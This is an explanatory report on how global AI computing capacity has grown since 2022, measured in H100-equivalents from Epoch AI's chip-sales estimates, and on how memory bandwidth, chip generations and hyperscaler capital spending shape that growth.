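# Growth in global AI computing capacity since 2022, and what could slow it

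## What is AI computing capacity and how is it counted?

AI computing capacity is the amount of arithmetic that the world's AI chips can do in a given time. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists examples including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium series. Most of the companies that design these chips do not publish how many they sell, so any world total requires a good deal of estimation. It also depends on the unit used. Epoch AI, which collects data on trends in AI, has produced the most detailed public estimate.

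### What the chips do

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and using it mostly means multiplying and adding them. An ordinary processor finishes each instruction as fast as it can before starting the next, while a GPU applies one instruction to many numbers at once. A course text from the University of Illinois describes the GPU's design as favoring throughput (instructions completed over a long window) over latency (the wait for any single instruction). Everyday apps would feel slow on a GPU, but a language model runs much faster on one than on an ordinary processor.

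Developers use the chips for two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, they run a model over a huge body of data and repeatedly adjust its weights to reduce its errors, often on thousands of chips for weeks or months. In inference, they run the trained model to answer requests or do tasks, which continues for as long as people use the model.

The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At its rated speed, one H100 would need about 8,000 years to do that much work, and 100,000 of them would need about a month. Real training runs take longer because chips seldom reach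 their rated speed.

### One unit for many chips

Chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to mean anything, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Older or deliberately slowed chips count as less than one H100e each. Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, counts as about 0.32 H100e. The H20, which Nvidia slowed to meet American export rules for China, counts as about 0.15.

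The H100 is the unit of comparison because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI chose 8-bit formats because it understands that they are now widely used for inference and for training at the major laboratories. Choosing another format would rarely change the ratios between chips much, since halving the number of bits usually doubles any chip's peak speed.

A more serious problem is that the formula leaves out whether data can reach a chip fast enough for it to run at peak speed. When a model generates text, the chip has to fetch weights from memory at every step, and large models also require data to pass between chips. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the speed and cost of inference with four constraints: arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency. H100e reflect only the first. Nvidia's H200, for example, has 141 gigabytes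 of memory to the H100's 80, but each counts as exactly one H100e in Epoch AI's data.

Epoch AI has since built an Inference Performance Index to measure some of what is missing. In its test, according to the Russian trade-press report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a model holds a context of 262,000 tokens (word fragments) in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones per request, as a software agent might in the middle of a long task. A GB300, a Blackwell-generation chip, scores eight times as high as an H200, a far wider gap than the one between their peak speeds. In mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the world's capacity for such work but only 50% of its peak computing power.

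So H100e probably understate how much recent hardware has added for agents with long contexts. But the index is also an estimate, and when Epoch AI checked it with the Kimi K3 model, the GB300's actual throughput was about half the predicted value. Peak arithmetic remains the common measure for totals across all uses, and others have adopted it with reservations. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the newsletter ChinaTalk counts in H100e but warns that memory and software also affect what a chip is worth.

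### Sales, stock, working chips and training runs

Four different quantities go by the name of "compute", and much confusion comes from swapping one for another.

Additions are the capacity of the chips sold in a given quarter or year. The stock is the sum of all additions so far. The first edition of Epoch AI's sales data showed a stock of more than 15 million H100e (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, January 2026).

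The stock in operation is smaller, though nobody knows well by how much. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not a data centre has switched them on. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a delay between Nvidia booking a sale and a customer such as OpenAI being able to use the chips. Installed chips also stand idle for part of the time. An estimate for China gives some idea of how large the gap could be. In the second half of ChinaTalk's study, Nick Corvino calculated from a list of workloads that the country needed at least 558,000 H100e for training and inference. He assumed that 20% of the whole fleet was working at a given moment, which raised the total to 2.8 million. His plausible range for that share was 10 to 30%, which implies a fleet of 1.9 to 5.6 million. The 2.8 million estimate nearly matches a separate count of China's chips,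 but it depends more on the assumed share than on the workloads.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model, measured in FLOP rather than FLOP per second. Running at peak speed, the world's entire January 2026 stock of AI computing capacity could have performed Grok 4's training in under five hours. No developer has access to nearly that much capacity. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the leading AI laboratories. A rise in the world stock therefore does not translate directly into larger training runs.

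### Growth factors and doubling times

People state the pace of growth either as a factor per year or as a doubling time. If a quantity multiplies by g every year, it doubles after T months, where g raised to the power T/12 equals 2. Taking logarithms gives

T = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

Epoch AI reports that additions to AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, which works out to doubling about every 9 months. An earlier edition of its data shows total available capacity growing 3.3× a year since 2022, or doubling about every 7 months. The difference between these rates is not evidence of a slowdown, because they describe different quantities over different periods.

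Even over the same period, additions and stock can grow at different rates. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that sales jump sixfold in one year and then grow 2.5× a year:

| Year | Additions | Growth of additions | Stock at year's end | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 6× | 7 | 7× |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5× | 22 | 3.1× |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5× | 59.5 | 2.7× |
| 5 | 93.75 | 2.5× | 153.25 | 2.6× |

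Sales settle into a steady pace in year 3, but the stock's growth rate keeps falling for years as the earlier surge recedes. Sales show a change of pace sooner than the stock does, though they also fluctuate more, especially when one chip generation replaces another. Epoch AI estimates that sales of the H100 and H200 fell from about 791,000 to 681,000 in the last quarter of 2024 as Blackwell arrived, while the total sold to date still rose from 2.9 to 3.6 million.

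### How Epoch AI estimates sales

Companies disclose revenue far more readily than unit sales. *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), the dataset behind Epoch AI's totals, therefore estimates the number of chips sold from revenue where possible.

Nvidia is the best-documented case. Epoch AI starts with the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter for data-centre "compute", which excludes networking equipment, and subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models, based mostly on what Nvidia's managers say when they present results, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to estimate how many chips were sold.

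Nvidia's revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 can be used to make a rough estimate of how many H100 and H200 chips it sold. The company reported $102.3 billion of compute revenue, or about $99 billion without software and cloud, which made up about 3%. The H20 accounted for about 13% of that $99 billion and the first Blackwell chips for $11 billion, which leaves about $75 billion for the H100 and H200. At $28,200 each, the middle of Epoch AI's price range for 2024, that comes to 2.7 million chips. Epoch AI's own total for calendar 2024 is almost the same.

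The chip prices used in these estimates are uncertain. Analysts cited by CNBC in March 2024 put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at $20,000 to $23,000 late that year. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, so part of its compute revenue pays for other components. For the GB200, a Blackwell product, Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 and calls this range "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower one.

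Epoch AI's estimates can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. (His slide gave 6 million for Blackwell because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.) Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is decent agreement for a method that isn't based on unit counts. However, the Hopper comparison is not a fully independent test, because Epoch AI had already raised the Hopper prices it assumed for 2024 and 2025, partly in light of Huang's figures. The Blackwell estimate is also about 15% below Huang's figure. Because Blackwell is the newer and faster generation, an undercount there would lower the capacity estimates for the most recent quarters, which matter most for detecting a slowdown.

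The evidence for Google is less direct. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, which had about $20 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in 2025. Roughly 65% of that came from custom AI chips, and Google probably accounted for 90% of those sales, or about $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price per chip by adding up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, and applying Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. At 50%, it would sell for $2,000, so the same revenue would imply 25% more chips. Epoch AI's estimate for the TPUv7 is $12,000, and outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

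The method has already failed once, for Amazon. Epoch AI first estimated 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based largely on the size of two data-centre sites that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic and on guesses about their share of the total. In late January 2026, Epoch AI was still "relatively confident" that there were more than 2 million. On 5 February, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", which could mean delivered or already running, and Epoch AI adopted that number. Its first estimate was 1.8 times the new figure. A Trainium2 has only about two-thirds of the computing power of an H100, so the error was roughly 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the time.

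Epoch AI relies on other analysts' estimates for Huawei, whose Ascend chips lead the Chinese market, and those estimates differ widely. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older 910B chips and 653,000 of the faster 910C. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each, and the US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI mostly followed SemiAnalysis, whose estimate was more detailed, and arrived at 530,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow, because Bernstein's numbers convert to about 394,000 H100e at Epoch AI's own rates, which is below it.

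Epoch AI estimates the capacity of chips from AMD and the Chinese designer Cambricon using revenue models like the one it uses for Nvidia. It leaves out Microsoft's and Meta's in-house chips, Intel's chips, and those of start-ups such as Cerebras. It believes all of these together make up less than 10% of the world's capacity.

### How far the totals can be trusted

In most of the published 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. For the last quarter of 2023, it is 1.4 times the lower bound for the H100 and about three times for Google's TPU v5p. Estimates of growth are more reliable than estimates of the total stock. If Epoch AI's prices were all 20% too high in every year, its estimate of the stock would be wrong but its growth factor would be right. Errors that change over time do distort growth, and they are most likely during a switch between chip generations,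 when both the mix of chips and their prices are changing. Epoch AI also converts company quarters into calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each period, which smooths out short swings.

The data still include chips that owners have scrapped. This has little effect on the total so far. Even if every A100 that Nvidia sold in 2022 were gone, the January 2026 stock would be only about 1.5% smaller, a difference of some 220,000 H100e. Owners also seem to be keeping old hardware. Earlier generations stayed in use for training frontier models for roughly four years, according to Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, and Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported in spring 2026 that the rental price of an H100, a chip launched in 2022, had risen by around 30% since November. Retirements would matter more if growth slowed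 sharply, because old chips would then make up a larger share of the stock.

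## How fast has capacity grown since 2022?

The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to an estimate Epoch AI published on 29 October 2026. In January 2026, Epoch AI had given a single rate of 3.3× a year for the whole period since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7× to 4.1×). It described that rate as growth in total available capacity but calculated it by fitting a line to quarterly sales, so both estimates measure growth in the capacity sold each quarter, over different periods. The newer estimate shows that this growth has slowed since 2023.

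### The quarterly record

The data behind the January estimate list sales by chip and by quarter. In the last quarter of 2022, Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs added about 91,000 H100e. Almost half of that was the A100 and its Chinese version, the A800, since Nvidia had only just begun to ship the H100. A year later the two companies' chips added about 534,000 H100e, and the growth factor follows directly:

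534,000 ÷ 91,000 ≈ 5.9

The H100 accounts for nearly 90% of the increase. The TPU figure for late 2022 leaves out October, but this has little effect on the estimate, since the growth factor is 5.8× with Google excluded.

The table below adds up Epoch AI's chip-by-chip estimates, in thousands of H100e. The first two rows contain only Nvidia's chips, because the TPU data start in the fourth quarter of 2022.

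| Quarter | Nvidia and Google | Growth on a year earlier | With Amazon, AMD and Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 71 | – | – |
| Q3 2022 | 74 | – | – |
| Q4 2022 | 91 | – | – |
| Q1 2023 | 117 | – | – |
| Q2 2023 | 245 | – | – |
| Q3 2023 | 394 | – | – |
| Q4 2023 | 534 | 5.9× | – |
| Q1 2024 | 693 | 5.9× | 925 |
| Q2 2024 | 824 | 3.4× | 1,119 |
| Q3 2024 | 1,015 | 2.6× | 1,361 |
| Q4 2024 | 1,521 | 2.9× | 1,903 |
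| Q1 2025 | 2,139 | 3.1× | 2,718 |
| Q2 2025 | 2,523 | 3.1× | 3,047 |
| Q3 2025 | 3,169 | 3.1× | 3,892 |

The data include Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024, so the world total appears to jump by 73% in one quarter, from 534,000 to 925,000 H100 equivalents. Nvidia and Google grew by 30% in that quarter. The rest of the jump comes from adding the other three companies, which were already selling chips before 2024.

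The third quarter of 2025 is the last complete quarter in this edition, which includes Nvidia's and Google's fourth-quarter sales only up to about the end of October. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives rounded totals of 16 million H100e sold by the end of September 2025 and 20 million by the end of December, which implies fourth-quarter sales of about 4 million.

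Epoch AI has also revised its earlier estimates for Google's TPUs. According to its *Changelog*, in late January 2026 it raised their estimated capacity by 36% but the number of chips by only 5%, because it concluded that Google had moved to newer, faster TPUs sooner than previously assumed. The table includes this change but predates the cut in Amazon's Trainium2 numbers described above, so the last column is somewhat too high. If the cut applied equally to every quarter, it would barely affect the growth rate.

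Most of the recent growth came from faster chips. In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold about 1.07 million AI chips with a combined capacity of 0.83 million H100e. A year later it sold slightly fewer, about 1.03 million, but their capacity was 2.4 million H100e. Slow H20s for China made up a quarter of the chips in the earlier quarter and almost none in the later one. Without them, the number of chips rose by 28%, still far less than the capacity. (Because each Blackwell chip contains two pieces of silicon, the amount of silicon grew more than the number of chips.)

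### Why one fitted line hid the change

For its January estimate, Epoch AI used a log-linear regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales:

ln(sales in quarter t) = a + b × t

The slope b is the growth per quarter, and e raised to the power 4b is the growth factor per year. Because the equation has only one slope, it gives a single growth rate, which is a kind of average if growth was fast at first and slower later. For example, if sales grow 6× in one year and 2.5× in each of the next two, they end up 6 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 37.5 times as high. Three years of steady growth at about 3.35× a year give the same total, so the two histories differ only in the quarters between the start and the end.

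Slow growth before the rush for H100s that followed ChatGPT's release also pulled the average down. Nvidia's quarterly sales rose only from about 71,000 to 77,000 H100e between the second and fourth quarters of 2022.

The Nvidia and Google column shows the poor fit clearly. A trend line fitted to its quarterly sales from early 2022 rises about 3.5× a year. Actual sales were 28% below that line in the first quarter of 2023, 28% above it in the fourth quarter of that year, and 17% below it by the third quarter of 2025. Random errors would scatter around the line, but sales moved from below it to above it and back, which means the growth rate changed.

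The confidence interval did not reflect this slowdown because it allows for uncertainty about the growth rate but assumes that the rate was constant. The slower pace was already visible in the January data. From the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, sales by all five makers grew 4.2×, or about 2.6× a year.

The fitted rate also depends on whether it includes Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which enter the data late, and on how it treats the unfinished last quarter. Epoch AI expected the late entries to have a minimal effect because the three companies made less than 10% of chips in early 2024. In its own table, however, they account for 25% of the capacity sold in that period, although more than half of this was Amazon's, the least certain part of the data. Including them raises the fitted rate from 3.5× to 3.9× a year. Counting the unfinished quarter as complete brings the rate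 back down to 3.4×, which may be why the published figure is as low as 3.3×. All of these rates lie within the published interval, but they show that the second digit of the January estimate is not very reliable.

Before it had data on other makers, Epoch AI calculated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3× a year since 2019. That estimate covers only Nvidia and measures the total stock of computing power instead of sales, so it is only loosely comparable to the newer figures. Still, it suggests that 2023 was unusual and that growth since then has been close to the earlier norm.

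### Signs of a further slowdown

Growth may also have slowed since 2024. Epoch AI found some evidence of this but judged it not statistically significant, meaning that random variation could plausibly have produced it.

Such a test can detect only a large change, because sales are uneven and there are only about ten quarters of data since the start of 2024. Steady growth of 2.5× a year is about 26% a quarter, and a lasting drop to 2× a year would lower that to 19%. In the January table, the quarterly growth of Nvidia's capacity ranged from 12% to 49% in 2024 and 2025, so 19% is well within the usual variation. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that growth has held steady.

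The gap between chip generations could also explain the weaker recent numbers. Nvidia had started shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by the time of the October estimate, but Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in its fiscal quarter ending in July. Customers who expect a much faster chip soon have a reason to delay orders, and Blackwell is no longer getting faster.

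Something similar happened before Blackwell. The capacity Nvidia sold grew by 19% in the second quarter of 2024 and by 22% in the third. When Blackwell arrived in the fourth, growth jumped to 49%, followed by 37% in the next quarter. Annualising a single quarter's growth would have given 2× a year in the second quarter and 4.9× in the fourth. One earlier case is weak evidence, but the explanation can be tested. If it is right, capacity sold should grow unusually fast in the first few quarters of large Rubin sales.

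Successive estimates weakly suggest a real slowdown. Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis found that the capacity added in 2025 was 2.7 times that added in 2024, while the October estimate of 2.5× also includes quarters from 2026. The lower average means that growth was slower in the newer quarters than in the older ones, unless changes to the data explain the difference. Epoch AI revised its Amazon figures and added the Chinese maker Cambricon during the year, which could easily account for a gap this small.

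### Google's TPUs in 2026

Computing capacity from Google's chips grew much faster than the world total in mid-2026. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Venkat Somala and Josh You estimated that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, and that the capacity shipped doubled to 2 million H100 equivalents. These are probably Broadcom's fiscal quarters, the third of which ended around the beginning of August.

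Capacity grew faster than the number of chips because the newer TPUs are more powerful. The estimates imply an average of about 2.1 H100e per chip in the second quarter and 2.5 in the third. A TPUv7 counts as 2.3, so some third-quarter chips were probably faster than that, although rounding in both numbers makes this uncertain. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom began production shipments of next-generation chips during the quarter, which is consistent with some chips being faster than a TPUv7.

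Broadcom's accounts also support a large increase. Its revenue from AI semiconductors reached $16.7 billion in that fiscal quarter, up 221% from a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. This total includes networking equipment and chips for other customers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* derives TPU sales from this kind of figure, so it isn't an independent check on the estimate.

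Growth over a full year is much less steep. In the January table, TPU sales were 0.63 million H100e in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.80 million in the third. Two million a year later is 2.5 to 3.2 times as much, not far above the trend for all chips. The number of TPUs hardly changed, from about 690,000 and 780,000 in those two quarters to 800,000 a year later. If the older figures still hold, TPU shipments must have dropped below 500,000 in the second quarter of 2026 and then recovered. Much of the doubling would then be a rebound from a weak quarter, perhaps caused by the change from one TPU generation to the next.

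Even so, a rebound of this size affects the world figures. If total sales had kept growing at 2.5× a year from about 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, they would have reached a little over 6 million in the second quarter of 2026. Google's extra million alone would have increased world sales by about 16%, more than half of one quarter's growth at that rate, so it could have made up for much of a lull at Nvidia.

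### The size of the stock

Epoch AI's first public total, more than 15 million H100e, appeared on 8 January 2026, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported. Adding up the revised table from later that month gives the following totals for earlier years:

| End of | Capacity added during the year (million H100e) | Stock (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
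| 2022 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 |

By the end of 2025, the chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of these were running by then if chips go into use one quarter after they are sold, or 12 million if they take two quarters. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. But Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server manufacturer, which still has to build and ship the servers, so the full delay can be longer.

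An outside estimate roughly agrees with these totals. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025, put the then-current stock at 10 million H100e, close to the January table's 9.6 million for the end of March 2025. But if the forecast's figure was for the start of 2025, it was about 45% higher than Epoch AI's 6.9 million for that date.

In 2025 the stock roughly tripled, while the capacity added during the year was only 2.7 times that added in 2024. The stock can grow faster than additions because its growth depends on how large the year's additions are compared with everything sold before:

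growth factor of the stock = 1 + (this year's additions ÷ last year's closing stock)

The world added computing capacity equal to 5.3 million H100 chips (H100e) in 2024, and the total stood at 6.9 million at the start of 2025. If additions in 2025 were 2.7 times as large, or about 14.3 million H100e, the total would grow to about 3.1 times its size over the year (1 + 14.3 ÷ 6.9).

If additions had always grown 2.7× a year, the stock would also have grown 2.7× a year, and each year's additions would make up 63% of the stock at the end of that year. After the surge of 2023, there was less older capacity relative to new additions, so chips sold in 2024 made up 77% of the stock at the end of that year. This figure is a little too high because the data omit everything sold before 2022 and some makers' sales before 2024. For Nvidia and Google alone, the share was 72%, still well above 63%.

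As in the invented example above, the growth rate of total capacity should now be falling towards the growth rate of additions, and it seems to be. In a November 2026 comparison by Jason Li, Epoch AI found that 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6× in a year, down from about 3× in 2025. This slowdown alone does not mean that demand or production is faltering.

These growth rates also give a rough estimate of the stock in 2026. The makers had sold about 12 million H100e by mid-2025. If Li's 2.6× covers the year to mid-2026, the stock had reached about 31 million by then. Starting from 20 million at the end of 2025 and assuming quarterly sales grow 2.5× a year gives the same number. One more quarter at that pace would bring the total to nearly 40 million H100e by the end of September. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a further update of the sales data on 24 November 2026, and a count based on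 it could differ from these extrapolations by several million.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* puts growth in the world's AI computing capacity much higher, at a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022. The sales data cannot support this figure because they leave out all chips sold before 2022. Dividing a recent total by the 47,000 H100e recorded for the first quarter of 2022 does give a factor of several hundred, but only because the first-quarter figure excludes those earlier chips.

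We can make a rough correction by assuming that Nvidia's stock grew about 2.3× in 2022, which means that year's additions were 1.3 times the starting stock. Nvidia added about 270,000 H100e that year, so the starting stock would have been around 200,000. The rise to some 31 million by mid-2026 would then be about 150-fold. Including other makers' older chips would lower this factor further.

### Memory bandwidth and inference capacity

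All of these figures count peak arithmetic, so they would overstate or understate growth in capacity if memory or the links between chips had improved at a different rate. Epoch AI also estimates the total memory bandwidth of AI chips, the amount of data they can read from and write to their own memory each second. It argues that this roughly indicates the world's capacity to serve AI models, since memory speed often limits inference. Its March 2026 estimate put the combined bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million terabytes per second, growing 4.1× a year.

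Epoch AI calculated this number by multiplying the number of chips of each type by that type's memory bandwidth. The main difficulty was that Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, although the H200 has faster memory. Epoch AI modelled the shift from H100s to H200s as an S-shaped curve fitted to press reports and Nvidia's disclosures. On those assumptions, H200s made up about 5% of Hopper shipments in the second quarter of 2024 and 85% by the first quarter of 2025. Varying the assumed versions of several chips gave growth rates between 4.0× and 4.5×. The estimate uses the same sales data as the compute totals, so any error in the number of chips affects both.

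Memory bandwidth and arithmetic capacity have both grown 4.1× a year when measured as running totals. The bandwidth total starts from zero in 2022, and the arithmetic total rose from about 0.28 million H100e at the end of 2022 to 20 million at the end of 2025. The 3.3× figure for arithmetic comes from quarterly sales, so the gap between it and the 4.1× for bandwidth doesn't show that memory is growing faster.

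Chip specifications suggest that memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than computing power. Dividing 70 million terabytes per second by 20 million H100e gives 3.5 terabytes per second per H100e, about the same as the 3.35 Nvidia lists for a single H100. An A100 has about 2 terabytes per second of bandwidth but counts as only 0.32 H100e, so it offers more than 6 terabytes per second per H100e. Since A100s dominated sales in 2022, the stock now has less bandwidth per unit of arithmetic than it had then.

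Capacity for AI agents has grown faster than peak arithmetic. Li's comparison also used the Inference Performance Index described above. By that measure, world capacity grew 4.6× in a year, compared with 2.6× for 8-bit arithmetic.

An agent works in many small steps, each of which uses intermediate results computed from everything it has read so far. Systems store these results instead of recomputing them. In long conversations, according to SemiAnalysis, the stored results strain the capacity of a chip's memory and have to move efficiently between machines. Agentic capacity therefore depends heavily on the amount of memory and the speed of the connections. Nvidia's most common Blackwell systems join 72 chips in one rack, which helps explain how agentic capacity could grow so quickly while bandwidth per unit of arithmetic did not improve.

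The 4.6× figure depends on predicted performance, which the Kimi K3 test described above suggests may be too high for Blackwell chips. These chips account for 73% of the measured capacity. If they all performed at half the predicted level, the 2026 total would fall to about 64% of the published value. Growth would then be 2.9× if the previous year's total stayed the same, but that total also included some Blackwell chips, so lowering it too would make growth higher. Agentic capacity therefore probably grew faster than arithmetic capacity, though by how much is uncertain.

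This advantage may not last. Much of it came from replacing Hopper chips with Blackwell ones, and Blackwell already supplies most of the capacity for this kind of work. Agentic capacity can keep outpacing arithmetic only if Rubin and its competitors bring another large improvement in memory or connections. Meanwhile, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated trends in the world's inference capacity and found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

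## What paid for the growth, and can spending keep rising?

The capacity that buyers add in a year equals the money they spend on chips times the capacity each dollar buys. When both factors grow, their growth factors multiply:

growth of capacity bought = growth of spending × growth of price-performance

Most of the spending on AI computing comes from Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the "hyperscalers" that own the largest clouds and data centres. Their capital expenditure, or capex, is their spending on lasting assets such as chips and buildings. By autumn 2026 it took up nearly all the cash their businesses generated, so further growth increasingly depends on outside funding and income from AI.

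### Spending times price-performance

Epoch AI went through the five companies' filings and added up their cash payments for property and equipment and their new finance leases, long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. The total grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 66% to 78%). Over almost the same period, the capacity that a dollar bought grew 49% a year (36% to 66%). Together they give

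1.72 × 1.49 ≈ 2.6

which is close to the 2.5× a year at which sales of capacity have grown since 2024. Taking the low ends of both intervals gives 2.3×, and the high ends give 3.0×, so a match this close owes something to luck.

Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the combined peak speed of all the chips sold in a quarter by their combined price. A longer comparison suggests that the 49% annual gain is not limited to recent years. Nvidia's 2025 GB300 chip is about 37 times as cost-effective as its 2016 P100, which also works out to a gain of about 49% a year.

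The price-performance figure is adjusted for inflation and the capex figure is not, but this hardly matters. Without the adjustment, price-performance grew 45% a year and the product is 2.5×.

Capex also includes buildings. Alphabet put about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking equipment, and the rest into data centres. Some capex is unrelated to AI. The research firm CreditSights estimated that AI infrastructure would take roughly 75% of hyperscaler capex in 2026, according to Silicon Canals. Capex would grow at the same rate as chip purchases only if chips took a constant share of it, and that share has changed a great deal.

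Capex by five companies also leaves out other chip buyers. The hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. In Nvidia's latest reported quarter, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of its data-centre revenue and other customers for $47.5 billion, according to the German market report *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is on course to invest about $86 billion in 2026, more than half as much as Meta.

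Figures for spending on chips alone avoid most of these problems. The first two columns below come from adding up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, which cover nearly all buyers and exclude buildings.

| Year | Chip spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Growth of spending | Growth of price-performance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 120 | 3.1× | 1.2× | 3.8× |
| 2025 | 196 | 1.6× | 1.9× | 3.1× |

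The product for 2025 is higher than the 2.7× that Epoch AI reported for additions that year. The two calculations use different units and possibly different editions of the sales data, so neither result is accurate to one decimal place.

Growth in 2024 came mainly from buyers tripling their spending on chips, which were only slightly better value than the year before. In 2025 spending grew by 63%, but Blackwell nearly doubled what a dollar bought, which made up for much of the slowdown. If price-performance had improved only as much as in 2024, capacity bought in 2025 would have grown about 2×. The steady 2.5× growth therefore depended on a new chip generation arriving just as spending growth fell.

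### Gains that cannot come twice

Spending on AI chips was able to more than triple in 2023 and triple again in 2024 because it started so low. The research firm Omdia put the AI chip market at just under $10 billion in 2022, according to UKTIN's *Omdia*. Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing chips rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $38.9 billion in the next, according to Epoch AI.

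At first, buyers paid for the growth without larger budgets. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows capital spending falling slightly, from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, while spending on AI chips roughly quadrupled. The hyperscalers must have moved money to AI chips from other purchases.

Global spending on AI chips equaled about 6% of hyperscaler capex in 2022, 25% in 2023, 50% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. These percentages are not true shares because the chip figures include other buyers, and the 2022 figure comes from a different source. But those differences are far too small to explain the jump. The ratio stopped rising after 2024, and chip spending has since grown about as fast as the budgets that fund it, which it can't outgrow for long.

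Quadrupling the market from $10 billion took $30 billion of extra spending, but quadrupling it from its 2025 level would take nearly $590 billion, more than the five hyperscalers' total capex that year.

Chip factories also had capacity that AI could take over. Second Thoughts points out that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the semiconductor industry was already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mainly for video games. By comparison, Nvidia was selling AI chips at a rate of little more than 4 million a year in the third quarter of 2024. Factories can switch to new designs fairly easily, so they could move production to AI chips without first building new plants.

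That comparison overstates the slack, since a data-centre chip uses far more silicon than most gaming chips and needs memory and packaging that they do not. But it explains how supply could grow sixfold in a year even though a new chip factory takes several years to build. A production line can switch to AI chips only once, so as AI takes a larger share of the most advanced lines, more of its growth has to come from new ones, which cost more and take longer.

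### Capex from 2023 to 2027

Vanguard's annual series shows how quickly budgets have grown since the pause of 2023. The later figures are the consensus of analysts' forecasts.

| Year | Hyperscaler capex (billion dollars) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 154 | 0.97× |
| 2024 | 241 | 1.6× |
| 2025 | 416 | 1.7× |
| 2026 | 777 | 1.9× |
| 2027 | about 1,100 | 1.4× |
| 2028 | about 1,200 | 1.1× |
| 2029 | about 1,100 | 0.9× |
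| 2030 | about 1,200 | 1.1× |

Vanguard lists the 2026 figure as actual spending, although it must include some forecast. It is also slightly higher than what the companies have announced. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined guidance of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 to $740 billion, which would be 73% to 78% more than in 2025 and suggests no slowdown in capex in 2026.

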